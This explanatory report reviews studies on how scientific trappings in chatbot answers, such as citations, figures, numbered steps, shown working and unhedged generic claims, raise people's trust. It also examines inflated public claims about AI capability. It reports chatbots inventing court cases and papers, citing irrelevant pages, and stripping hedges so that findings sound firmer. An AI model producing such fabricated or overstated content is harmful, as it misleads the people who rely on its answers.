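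A link to a scientific source that supported the statement made no significant difference (p = 0.34), and neither did a profile that mentioned a medical background. The link's lack of effect is odd if people are looking for evidence, because they could have used it to check the statement, whereas anyone can type "Dr." in front of a name. But Li and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory, and with 180 people it could easily have missed a small effect. Participants may also have overlooked the link, which came after the text of the post.

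### Trust in science and false stories

If marks of science can mislead people, those who trust science most might be misled most easily. O’Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) tested this in *Misplaced trust* using false news stories. Two experiments, with 532 and 472 Americans, used a story that a government laboratory had created a fictional "Valza virus" and covered it up. Another, with 605 people, used a story that genetically modified food causes tumours. Half of the participants read a version citing university scientists and their studies, and the other half read one citing activists. The table gives the average belief in the story, on a scale from 1 to 5, among people whose trust in science was one standard deviation above or below the mean.

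| Story | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, first experiment | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Virus, second experiment | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Modified food | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

Citing scientists raised belief by 0.6 to 0.9 points among people with high trust in science, but made little difference among people with low trust. In the first experiment, it also made people with high trust more willing to share the story, but the second experiment did not clearly confirm this.

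In all three experiments in the table, people with low trust in science believed the scientific version at least as much as people with high trust did. This contradicts a University of Pennsylvania press release, which reported that people who trust science are more likely to believe false claims with scientific references "than people who do not trust science". People with high trust believed the activists' version much less than people with low trust did, but much of that advantage disappeared when the same story cited scientists.

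The low-trust figures may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Five of the eight items in the trust scale criticized science, so someone who strongly agreed with every item would have scored 2.5 out of 5, about one standard deviation below the mean. The same person would have given the false story the highest credibility rating. This habit can't explain the effect of citing scientists, since the researchers randomly assigned who saw which version.

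People who knew more about scientific methods believed the stories less, whichever version they read. In a further experiment, with 382 people, researchers tried to produce a critical attitude directly. Australian Science Communicators' *Trust the Science* (2021) describes how, before reading, some participants listed three ways science had benefited humanity, while others gave examples of people needing to think for themselves instead of blindly trusting the media or other sources. Of the two tasks, only the second reduced belief in the false stories. Since every story was false, the experiment can't show whether this task improved people's judgement or made them suspicious of everything, as a blanket warning might.

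### Why marks of science persuade

Psychologists have several explanations for these results. People may defer to a source they find credible, they may feel that they understand something better when it sounds scientific, or they may mistake extra detail for extra evidence. Most of the experiments are consistent with more than one of these explanations, but a few distinguish between them.

Hoogeveen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of deference, because the statements had no content that could persuade anyone and the scientist's were no more detailed than the guru's. Participants kept reading after they saw a scientist's name. They spent slightly longer on the scientist's statement than on the guru's, a median of 28.3 seconds against 27.0, but remembered its words no better.

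People also prefer explanations that are longer, list more causes or add an empty label, according to earlier findings cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. Irrelevant neuroscience usually makes a text longer, which makes some experiments hard to interpret. An article from the British Psychological Society criticised one such experiment, on educational neuroscience, because the version with added neuroscience was also longer and had more pictures. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of length and neuroscience and found that each made explanations more satisfying, so detail can account for only part of the effect.

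*Idea Technology and Ideology*, which summarises these follow-up studies, reports that any reference to the brain was enough to produce the effect, even without technical language. When people had to choose between a good explanation and a bad one, they usually chose correctly, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

The meta-analysis offers some evidence that irrelevant neuroscience increases people's feeling of understanding more than their agreement. In experiments where each person saw only one version of a text, it raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement with the text's conclusions by only 0.09. In a 2014 study by Rhodes and colleagues, it raised people's sense of understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, but they were no better at spotting a flaw in the research described and no more convinced by it.

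### When deferring to science is reasonable

Most participants in these experiments were being sensible rather than gullible, since nobody can check every scientific claim. Hoogeveen and colleagues argue that when people can't judge a claim themselves, it is rational to suspend judgement or rely on what they know about the source. Implausibility is a poor reason to reject what scientists say, because many of their discoveries sounded implausible at first. The idea of injecting people with a virus to prevent disease did, for example.

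The statements in the experiment were meaningless, so no source could have made them true. But readers often can't tell whether a sentence they don't understand is meaningless or just too difficult for them, and the scientists' statements they have failed to understand before were far more often too difficult. O'Brien and his co-authors were concerned that trust applied too broadly leaves people open to pseudoscience, but they told The Journalist's Resource that they had not concluded that trusting science is risky.

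Accepting the marks of science without the substance is a mistake, and how serious it is depends on how often one appears without the other. Suppose the cook has 100 answers from a chatbot, 80 right and 20 wrong. If 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones mention a scientific study, an answer that mentions a study has a 92% chance of being right (60 out of 65), compared with 57% for one that doesn't (20 out of 35). She would be right to trust the first kind more. But if 15 of the wrong answers mention a study instead of 5, the chance is 80% for both kinds, and the mention doesn't help her judge which answers are right.

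People who show signs of expertise usually have it, because faking it is risky. A scientist who invents results can lose their career, and a journal's reviewers may notice an equation that makes no sense. The researchers removed these safeguards by inventing their scientists and equations, which participants had little reason to expect. A language model can also produce signs of expertise without the substance, as ChatGPT did when it invented court cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

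### What to expect of chatbot answers

None of these experiments tested chatbot answers, so they provide only hypotheses about chatbots. If the results carry over, scientific framing would raise trust in an answer slightly, probably by less than half a standard deviation. The effect would be strongest when the reader doesn't know the subject, and a general education wouldn't prevent it, since Eriksson's participants all had postgraduate degrees. It would also look larger when participants rate how good an answer is than when they report whether they believe it.

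The details of the framing should matter too. Naming a well-known institution in the first line will probably increase trust in an answer more than a link at the end, and decorative charts may have no effect. Longer answers should seem more convincing whether or not they are scientific, as Steyvers and colleagues found with language models' explanations.

It is harder to predict whether scientific framing makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Weisberg's results suggest that it does, because irrelevant neuroscience helped bad explanations most, but Väth and colleagues did not confirm that difference. To find out, researchers would need to add the same scientific framing to both right and wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot tells the cook that rice keeps for ten days because refrigeration slows the growth of *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium often found in rice. The part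 about the bacterium is true and may make her feel that she understands why the rice is safe, but it would support "four days" just as well.

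## Features that make a chatbot's answer look scientific

The chatbot's answer that leftover rice keeps for ten days would look more scientific if it included a general scientific claim (refrigeration stops bacteria from growing), a figure (a fridge temperature of 4°C), an orderly layout (three numbered steps for storing the rice) and a citation (a link to a page about leftovers), but ten days would still be wrong.

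Researchers have studied several of these features in AI-written text. Most studies measured how people rated the text, and few included wrong answers, so they can seldom show whether people trusted the right answers.

### Adding references to the same answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of references on trust among 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. They took nine answers from the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants read all nine in random order and rated each on seven-point scales for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score and also asked participants how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

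Participants were randomly assigned to six groups, and every group read the same wording. The table compares each group's ratings with those of people who saw a plain AI answer without links.

| What the group saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The text laid out as an ordinary search result and labelled as not created by AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with clickable references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
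| AI answer with colours marking more and less certain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the percentage of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer after an explanation of how Google's AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

References raised trust by 0.09 points, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. To see how easily chance could produce such a small effect, Li and Aral had a computer reassign participants to groups at random 500 times. A difference at least this large appeared in about 3% of these reassignments, so the effect is probably real. An effect of this size would have been easy to miss in the much smaller experiment with medical posts, in which a link made no clear difference.

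The same check also weakens the paper's conclusion that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. Random reassignment produced, 27% of the time, a trust gap as large as the one in the experiment. There was better evidence that people were less willing to share an answer labelled as AI.

To test bad references, the researchers replaced one link in seven of the nine answers. The new link was broken or invalid in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Everyone in the reference group saw the bad version of three answers and the original version of the other four. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with a bad link, a difference that chance could easily explain.

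Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are wrong or invented. Their test was mild because they replaced only one link per answer and left any others intact. People might respond differently if all of an answer's references were invented. But the researchers had told participants at the start that some information might be fictitious, which should have made them more careful than usual.

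The researchers did not alter the other two answers because they already contained errors from Google's AI. The vaccine answer gave a much narrower age range for a booster than the article it cited. The answer on government policies to fight inflation included measures for fighting *deflation*, such as cutting taxes and raising public spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three topics on which references clearly raised trust, even though the cited article's title should have made people doubt the answer. References didn't clearly raise trust in the vaccine answer. Two wrong answers are too few to show how references affect people's general ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

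References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, and more among people outside the technology industry than among those in it. The paper's conclusion also names people with little experience of generative AI, but according to its results section, experience did not significantly change the effect of references.

### Highlights, user ratings and explanations

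Li and Aral highlighted statements in green if they had a valid reference, and in orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlights than for answers with both colours.

If people saw the two versions about equally often, the average fall in trust of 0.16 and the gap of 0.34 between versions mean that orange highlighting alone lowered trust by about 0.33, while orange and green together left it almost unchanged. This suggests that the paper is wrong to conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it shows high or low confidence. Nobody saw green alone, so the experiment can't show how marking only high confidence affects trust.

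It may have been sensible to trust the orange-only answers less, since the highlighted claims were in dispute. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so it isn't clear whether they doubted only the highlighted sentences or everything in it.

The percentages of satisfied users, by contrast, contained no information, because the researchers drew them at random, between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was low. On average, people who saw a percentage trusted the answers about as much as people who saw none, but this average hides the difference between high and low percentages.

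The explanation made no difference on average either, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. It listed some limitations of AI search but also included the claim that Google's system could "significantly mitigate" problems such as hallucination. People with no experience of the product may have had little reason to doubt that claim.

### One citation, five citations and random ones

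*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 online participants each typed ten of their own questions into a website. The site passed the questions to GPT-4 and returned answers of up to three sentences, with no citations, one citation or five, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

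Some participants saw citations to pages that Google found when the website searched for the text of the answer. Others saw citations that the website picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a small number, and people had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. Even the relevant citations weren't the sources of the answer, because GPT-4 wrote it before the search.

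Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation and five citations each raised trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and five did not clearly raise it more than one.

The paper's abstract reports that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is thin. After adjusting for factors such as age and education, trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. This implies that trust was about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, but the researchers don't report whether that difference is reliably above zero. Their only direct comparison of random citations with none used answers whose citations people had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, not clearly different from the 7.73 for answers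 without citations.

The 0.27-point gap in trust between relevant and random citations is also surprisingly large, because the two looked identical until someone checked them, and people checked only about one cited answer in ten. Checks could explain the whole gap only if finding a random citation lowered trust by almost three points, but the answers with random citations that people checked scored less than one point below the average for cited answers. Part of the gap was therefore probably due to chance differences between the groups or the questions they asked. If so, the abstract may be right, and an unchecked random citation may raise trust about as much as a relevant one.

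The researchers did not assess whether GPT-4's answers were correct, so a higher rating could have been more or less accurate.

### How often readers check

The usual defence of citations is that they let readers check an answer, which other marks of science often don't. How much this helps depends on how many readers check. Ding and colleagues recorded a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which happened for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Doing so showed only a web address, from which a reader can sometimes tell that a page is on the wrong subject, but not that it contradicts the answer.

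Checking was less rare when counted by person, as 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least once over ten questions. The share was 25% among those who saw one citation per answer and 58% among those who saw five, although five citation numbers are also easier to touch with the mouse by accident.

Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check when they are suspicious, but since participants chose when to check, checking may also have made them suspicious. Discovering a random citation didn't noticeably lower their trust in later answers, so participants seem to have treated it as a fault in one answer rather than a reason to doubt the chatbot.

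In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references made 0.33 more clicks per answer than people who saw the plain AI answer, and spent about six seconds longer on the page. The count included every click, even those on the rating questions, so the number of links people opened is unknown. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened about one link for every three answers. The difference in clicks shrank as the experiment went on. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they read, but a bad reference in that answer didn't clearly lower their trust in it.

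Suppose a user receives 100 answers with citations, 20 of which are wrong, and the page cited in each wrong answer would reveal the mistake. If she opens the links for ten answers chosen at random, she will find two of the 20 mistakes on average. She will find more if she chooses the answers that deserve doubt, but fewer if she trusts answers because they have citations and so checks fewer of them.

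In the study by Seymour and colleagues, 20 students used Copilot, which cited websites in its answers. One told the interviewers that there was no point in spending more time on the cited website if the answer already had the necessary information. Another liked being able to trace the data, which the student took to mean that the chatbot wasn't making things up. The researchers suggest that students are used to citations in academic papers, where they are usually accurate.

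### A citation about the wrong thyme

One of these students asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The answer cited a page from an organisation called Sage & Thyme, but the page offered training in how to talk to people in distress, and the name was a mnemonic for the steps of the conversation. Before the interviewer asked what the page was about, the student had noticed that it came from a National Health Service trust and thought that web addresses ending in ".org.uk" were usually more legitimate.

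The student had been right about the address and the health service, but neither had anything to do with the herb. Even after discovering this, the student thought the answer was correct because drawbacks such as excessive bleeding or bruising sounded logical, though the irrelevant page raised some doubt about whether they were true.

This is one conversation, and the student might never have read the page closely without the interviewer's question. Seymour and colleagues didn't compare answers with and without citations, so their interviews can show how a citation reassures someone, but not how often or by how much. The case is still a useful guide to checking a citation. The cook should first check whether the page is about storing cooked rice, then whether it gives the same number of days, and only then consider the website's reputation.

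Seymour and colleagues doubt that citations can solve the problem of false answers, because a language model can make the same kind of mistake in a citation as in an answer. They reviewed Copilot's answers and found that spurious citations looked as plausible as errors in the text. This is a good argument against trusting a citation without opening it, but a less convincing one against citations in general, since a bad link is often easier to recognise than a bad answer. The student, for example, knew too little about thyme to judge the drawbacks, but could see at once that a page about difficult conversations didn't support them.

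Students who planned to check facts often intended to use a search engine. Copilot also bases its answers on web searches, so they could easily have landed on the same pages. Finding a page again shows that Copilot didn't invent it, but doesn't add evidence that the page is right.

### Figures and specific facts

An answer can also look scientific because it is full of figures, dates and names. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) saw this in two workshops with 26 girls of middle-school age in the United States. The girls marked screenshots of five ChatGPT answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three of the answers were wrong, and the girls marked those three as correct in 59% of their judgements.

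One wrong answer was a list of seven research papers on machine learning, with titles, authors and years of publication. Slightly more than half of the girls thought it was correct. One explained that "the answer shows dates and specific years", and the relevance of the titles was also given as a reason. These are reasonable things to look for in a list of papers, but ChatGPT can invent papers, as it invented court cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. The girls could have checked whether the papers existed only by searching for the titles.

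The girls' explanations suggest that details persuaded them, but people don't always know why they believe something. The researchers didn't compare the list with a version without dates. The 59% also covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the girls trusted right answers more.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass a news article along a chain of 100 steps, as in the game of telephone. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts. The article, which the researchers had invented, described a city's plan to renovate its libraries and contained 26 trackable details. After 100 steps, about nine details were left on average, and the text had shrunk from 195 words to about 50.

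The researchers then asked about 200 people to read either the original or a version from the end of the chain. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the others. Most readers of the relayed version still knew how much the project would cost and how many residents supported it, but almost none knew how many jobs it would create or which councilman had opposed it.

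Readers also rated the relayed version as less sufficient than the original, at 2.86 out of 7 compared with 3.49. They noticed that information was missing, although they could hardly have known that it included the main critic's name. Readers of the relayed version supported the project about as much as readers of the original did. The relayed article was also much shorter, so the difference in ratings can't be credited to figures alone. Neither study tested whether adding a figure such as 4°C to a false answer makes people believe it.

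### Numbered steps and shown working

Layout seems to have persuaded the girls in the workshops too. The wrong answer that fooled the most girls (73%) gave four numbered steps for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. One girl thought it was correct because "it labels out the steps". Solyst and colleagues call this "aesthetic legitimacy", meaning that an answer seems right because it looks like a right answer.

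Numbered steps are a sensible way to give instructions, and they make an answer easier to test. Anyone with Google Docs open could have pressed the keys and found within seconds that the instructions were wrong. The girls in the workshop saw only screenshots, so they may have seemed more trusting than they would be at a computer.

The third wrong answer was a multiplication, 32,874 × 34,918, with the working shown. The paper gives ChatGPT's result as 1147010, but the correct product is 1,147,894,332. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 gives a product of 900 million, which shows that the result was far too small. About half of the girls thought it was correct. Some trusted it because it seemed to follow the normal process of multiplication, and others because they assumed that a computer program could do anything a calculator can.

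In one workshop, 67% of the girls accepted the wrong answer to this question as correct. In the other, some girls noticed a problem in the working and did the multiplication themselves, and others saw this and did the same. Only 36% of that group called the answer correct, and most marked it as wrong. Showing the working can therefore have opposite effects, since it reassured girls who only noticed that it was there but helped those who followed it catch the mistake.

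With 12 girls in one workshop and 14 in the other, the difference could also be due to who happened to attend. The researchers did not show anyone the multiplication without its working, so they couldn't measure how much the working added to the girls' trust.

Showing the working should be most useful when the reader knows the method. The girls had learned multiplication at school, but the cook probably can't check an account of how fast bacteria multiply at 4°C. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, long explanations made readers trust answers more but judge them no better, and several lines of working may have the same effect on the cook.

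Many chatbots now display some of their reasoning before they give an answer. The girls in the workshops saw an older ChatGPT that put its working inside the answer, so their reactions aren't evidence of how people respond to the newer format. Solyst and colleagues warn that the reasoning a chatbot shows may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, which applies to both formats. A mistake in the working is a good reason to doubt the answer, but the answer can still be wrong when the reader finds no mistake.

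### Lost hedges

Scientists often hedge, using words such as "may" or "suggests" to show that a finding is uncertain. A chatbot that summarises their work can drop these words. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model rewrite a news article repeatedly, about half of the hedges were gone after the first rewrite. People commonly read text that an AI system has rewritten once, though few read text that has been through 100 AI systems. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, that is one rewrite, and if another AI system wrote the page from a scientific paper, it is two.

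The researchers call this "certainty inflation", because a tentative claim can become a firm one. But the article contained only two hedges, and some of its claims disappeared as quickly as the hedges. The model may sometimes have removed a hedge by deleting the whole sentence, which makes a text less complete but not more certain.

In a second, more direct test of certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts with the same information about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the benefits speculative, and the most assertive called them a "mathematical fact". The original texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4. The model had made the cautious texts more assertive and the assertive texts more cautious, and the second change was larger.

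About 200 people then read one hedged text and one assertive text, either in the original version or after the chain, and rated the texts on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
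| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers found both relayed texts more credible than the originals, even though one had become firmer and the other more cautious, so losing hedges can't explain both results. Readers may prefer a moderate tone, or the originals may have put them off because the researchers deliberately wrote them to sound extreme. The model also changed the texts in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

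Higher credibility didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners. The experiment measured only stated intentions, but this result suggests that people may not act on every answer they rate highly. All the texts made the same basic claims, so the experiment can't show whether the rewriting would make a false claim more believable than a true one.

### General claims without qualifications

Removing a hedge often leaves a general claim such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Linguists call these claims generics. They are in the present tense and don't specify whether they apply to some people, most or all. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how people read generics with how they read more careful versions.

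The researchers took 18 conclusions from recent papers in leading psychology and medical journals and wrote each one as a generic ("statins reduce"), in the past tense ("statins reduced") and with a hedge ("statins might reduce" or "the study suggests that statins reduce"). The 432 participants were 192 laypeople, with at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each person saw only one version of a conclusion and rated how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it (its "impact"). The researchers also collected 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

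The table shows how the other two wordings compared with the generic, on five-point scales and across all groups, including the chatbots.

| Wording | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Generics made findings seem to apply more widely, but the past tense was the most credible by a very small margin. That margin seems to have come mainly from psychologists and biomedical researchers, who responded more favourably to the past tense than laypeople did. For laypeople, the difference in credibility was probably close to zero, so a writer who replaces "reduce" with "reduced" seems to lose little or no credibility with the public.

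This experiment comes closer than most to changing only one feature, because the subject and the finding stayed the same, but the wording also changes what the sentence claims. "Statins reduced the risk" describes what happened in a study, while "statins reduce the risk" is about statins in general, so people who thought the second applied more widely may have read it correctly. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their questions didn't fully separate how broad a claim sounds from how broadly people believe it applies. They measured only ratings and didn't test false claims, since all 18 conclusions came from published research.

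Experts judged the same generics to apply less widely than laypeople did. Psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. Both groups of experts also found the generics somewhat less credible. A scientist who writes "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" may be thinking of the people in a few studies, while a lay reader thinks of people in general.

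ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of generics 1.05 points higher than laypeople did on the same five-point scale, and DeepSeek rated it 0.69 points higher. Both also rated the claims as applying more widely. The ratings show a consistent pattern in each chatbot's responses, though they aren't evidence that it believes anything. This pattern may help to explain why chatbots use generics so freely. Peters and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models replaced qualified claims with generics when they summarised scientific texts.

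The researchers asked people and chatbots how best to report that a treatment had a statistically significant effect of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic statement. DeepSeek also preferred "suggests", but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time. One of its explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts.

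The phrase "this study suggests" was popular, although hedged claims received lower credibility ratings. This is probably because the ratings combined the phrase with "might", which many participants criticised as too vague. One commented that nobody needs a study to claim that something might be true. "This study suggests" also expresses doubt, but it mentions a study, which is a mark of science.

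A cook checking a chatbot's answer about storing rice can start with any generic, a broad claim that leaves out the limits of the finding behind it. A study might have found that refrigeration slowed the growth of bacteria in rice over a few days. If the chatbot turns this into "refrigeration stops bacteria from growing", keeping the rice for ten days sounds safe, although the study wouldn't support that. The cook can ask the chatbot which study it means, how long the researchers kept the rice and at what temperature, then look for those details on the page it cites.

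## Scientific language in public claims about AI

Companies also use marks of science to describe whole AI systems. Between 2023 and 2025, Microsoft published a long research paper about GPT-4, and OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored near the top in a bar exam and compared the next major version to someone with a doctorate. Each claim had some support but went beyond its evidence. To judge how far, a reader needs to know which system the company tested, what it compared the system with, and whether an outsider could have disproved the claim.

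### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published a 155-page paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes their conclusion that GPT-4 was "a significant step towards AGI". Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which made GPT-4.

*Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, describes some of the tests. The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer was to lay the eggs on the book in three rows and rest the laptop on top. They also asked it for a program that would draw a unicorn, deleted the code for the horn, and asked it to restore the unicorn. GPT-4 did so, which is better evidence than the first drawing because the model had to identify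 the missing part. Examples like these show that a model can do something, but not how often it succeeds. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, said such behaviours were "not always consistent".

Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the researchers themselves described their approach as subjective and informal. Most people who saw the title would never have read that admission. Bubeck and his colleague Peter Lee said they had chosen the title to capture other researchers' imagination.

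More seriously, outsiders couldn't repeat the tests. The researchers had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, so if that version failed at the egg puzzle, it would not count against the claim.

Hanna and Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, dismissed "Sparks" as a "paper shaped object" on their podcast in December 2025, and said much the same of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The label fits the second paper less well, because that paper scores ten abilities separately and critics can dispute each score and weight.

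Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* that numbers inside fairly simple statistical models correlate with facts about the outside world, and nobody calls those models intelligent. Some researchers had found such correlations in language models and taken them as a sign of human-like intelligence. This argument doesn't refute "Sparks", which relied on what GPT-4 could do rather than on its internal numbers, but a reader can still ask whether any demonstration would seem as impressive if a simpler program had done it.

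### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) initially accepted the reported score of 298 out of 400 and asked who the test takers were. The table shows the percentage of each group of test takers that GPT-4 would have beaten with that score.

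| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| People who took it in July | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| People taking it for the first time | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Every row uses the same score. The February figure is high because most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. In the charts Martínez used, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July.

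OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at its percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who tested GPT-4 mentioned in a footnote that its score approached the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration". Martínez found that a February chart from Illinois gave about that result, but a July chart did not.

The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume the scores follow a bell curve. The paper's abstract gives 48 instead of 45 for people who passed, but 48 is the paper's figure for a score of 300. The essay figure for people who passed is especially rough, because Martínez left out everyone with an essay score below 135, some of whom would have passed because of their multiple-choice answers.

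The essay score is also uncertain. Official graders use a detailed marking guide, train for the task and practise on the same essays until their marks agree. The researchers who marked GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they did not report using such a guide or having such training. They compared its essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown.

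When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original figure. Its score depended on the prompt. With a bare request to answer the question, it got 70.9%, which would have beaten 64% of first-time candidates. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%, which would have beaten 87%. Someone who simply types a legal question into a chatbot is closer to making the bare request.

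VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Either way, GPT-4 passed, because it scored above 270, the most common pass mark. It also did far better than GPT-3.5, which would have beaten about 2% of first-time candidates. The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam was therefore fair, but "top 10%" was misleading. Neither claim is a good guide to a chatbot's legal ability in December 2026, and someone who remembers only the correction may now expect too little.

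Passing the exam is also different from doing a lawyer's job. The exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, and it doesn't test whether a candidate can find real precedents, whereas ChatGPT gave the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* precedents that didn't exist.

### "A PhD-level expert in anything"

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman told the audience that it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything".

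The written announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), is more modest. In a passage about the chatbot's tone, it uses the phrase "helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence" to describe how a conversation should feel. It also states that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional.

In test results published by OpenAI, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a mathematics competition for high school students, and a version for Pro subscribers scored 88.4% on a test of extremely difficult science questions. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 did as well as the experts or better in roughly half of the cases and worse in the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of expertise in "anything".

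The results also came from the model running at high reasoning effort, which OpenAI described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. By default, the product chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and switched to a smaller model when users reached their limit. If the home cook had used up her free allowance before she asked about rice, her answer would have come from the smaller model rather than the one in the headlines.

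OpenAI reported that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of an earlier model, GPT-4o. Without GPT-4o's error rate, readers can't tell whether this means a fall from 20% to 11% or from 2% to 1.1%. Users would need to check answers far more often in the first case.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, suspected that the launch was "mostly marketing". According to Analytics India Magazine, Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, accepted that chatbots had some PhD-level abilities but said they could still make simple mistakes in high school maths and counting.

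By late 2026 the comparison was too modest for mathematics and still too generous for everyday facts, so one academic level can't describe both.

### A proof that others could check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that there was a four-page note and the source code, but no research paper. "Sparks" had looked far more like science, but Alpöge's source code was 17 million lines of Lean, so other people could run the proof through a checker themselves.

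The phrase "checked in Lean" can also make a result sound better verified than it is. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with code for the proof-checking software Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered these main theorems, but a reader who knew only that the papers came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

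Buzzard's post set out four tests for such code, and eight days later Alpöge's proof gave mathematicians a reason to use them. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the announcement, they reported that it passed all four:

1. The Riemann hypothesis was stated correctly. The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
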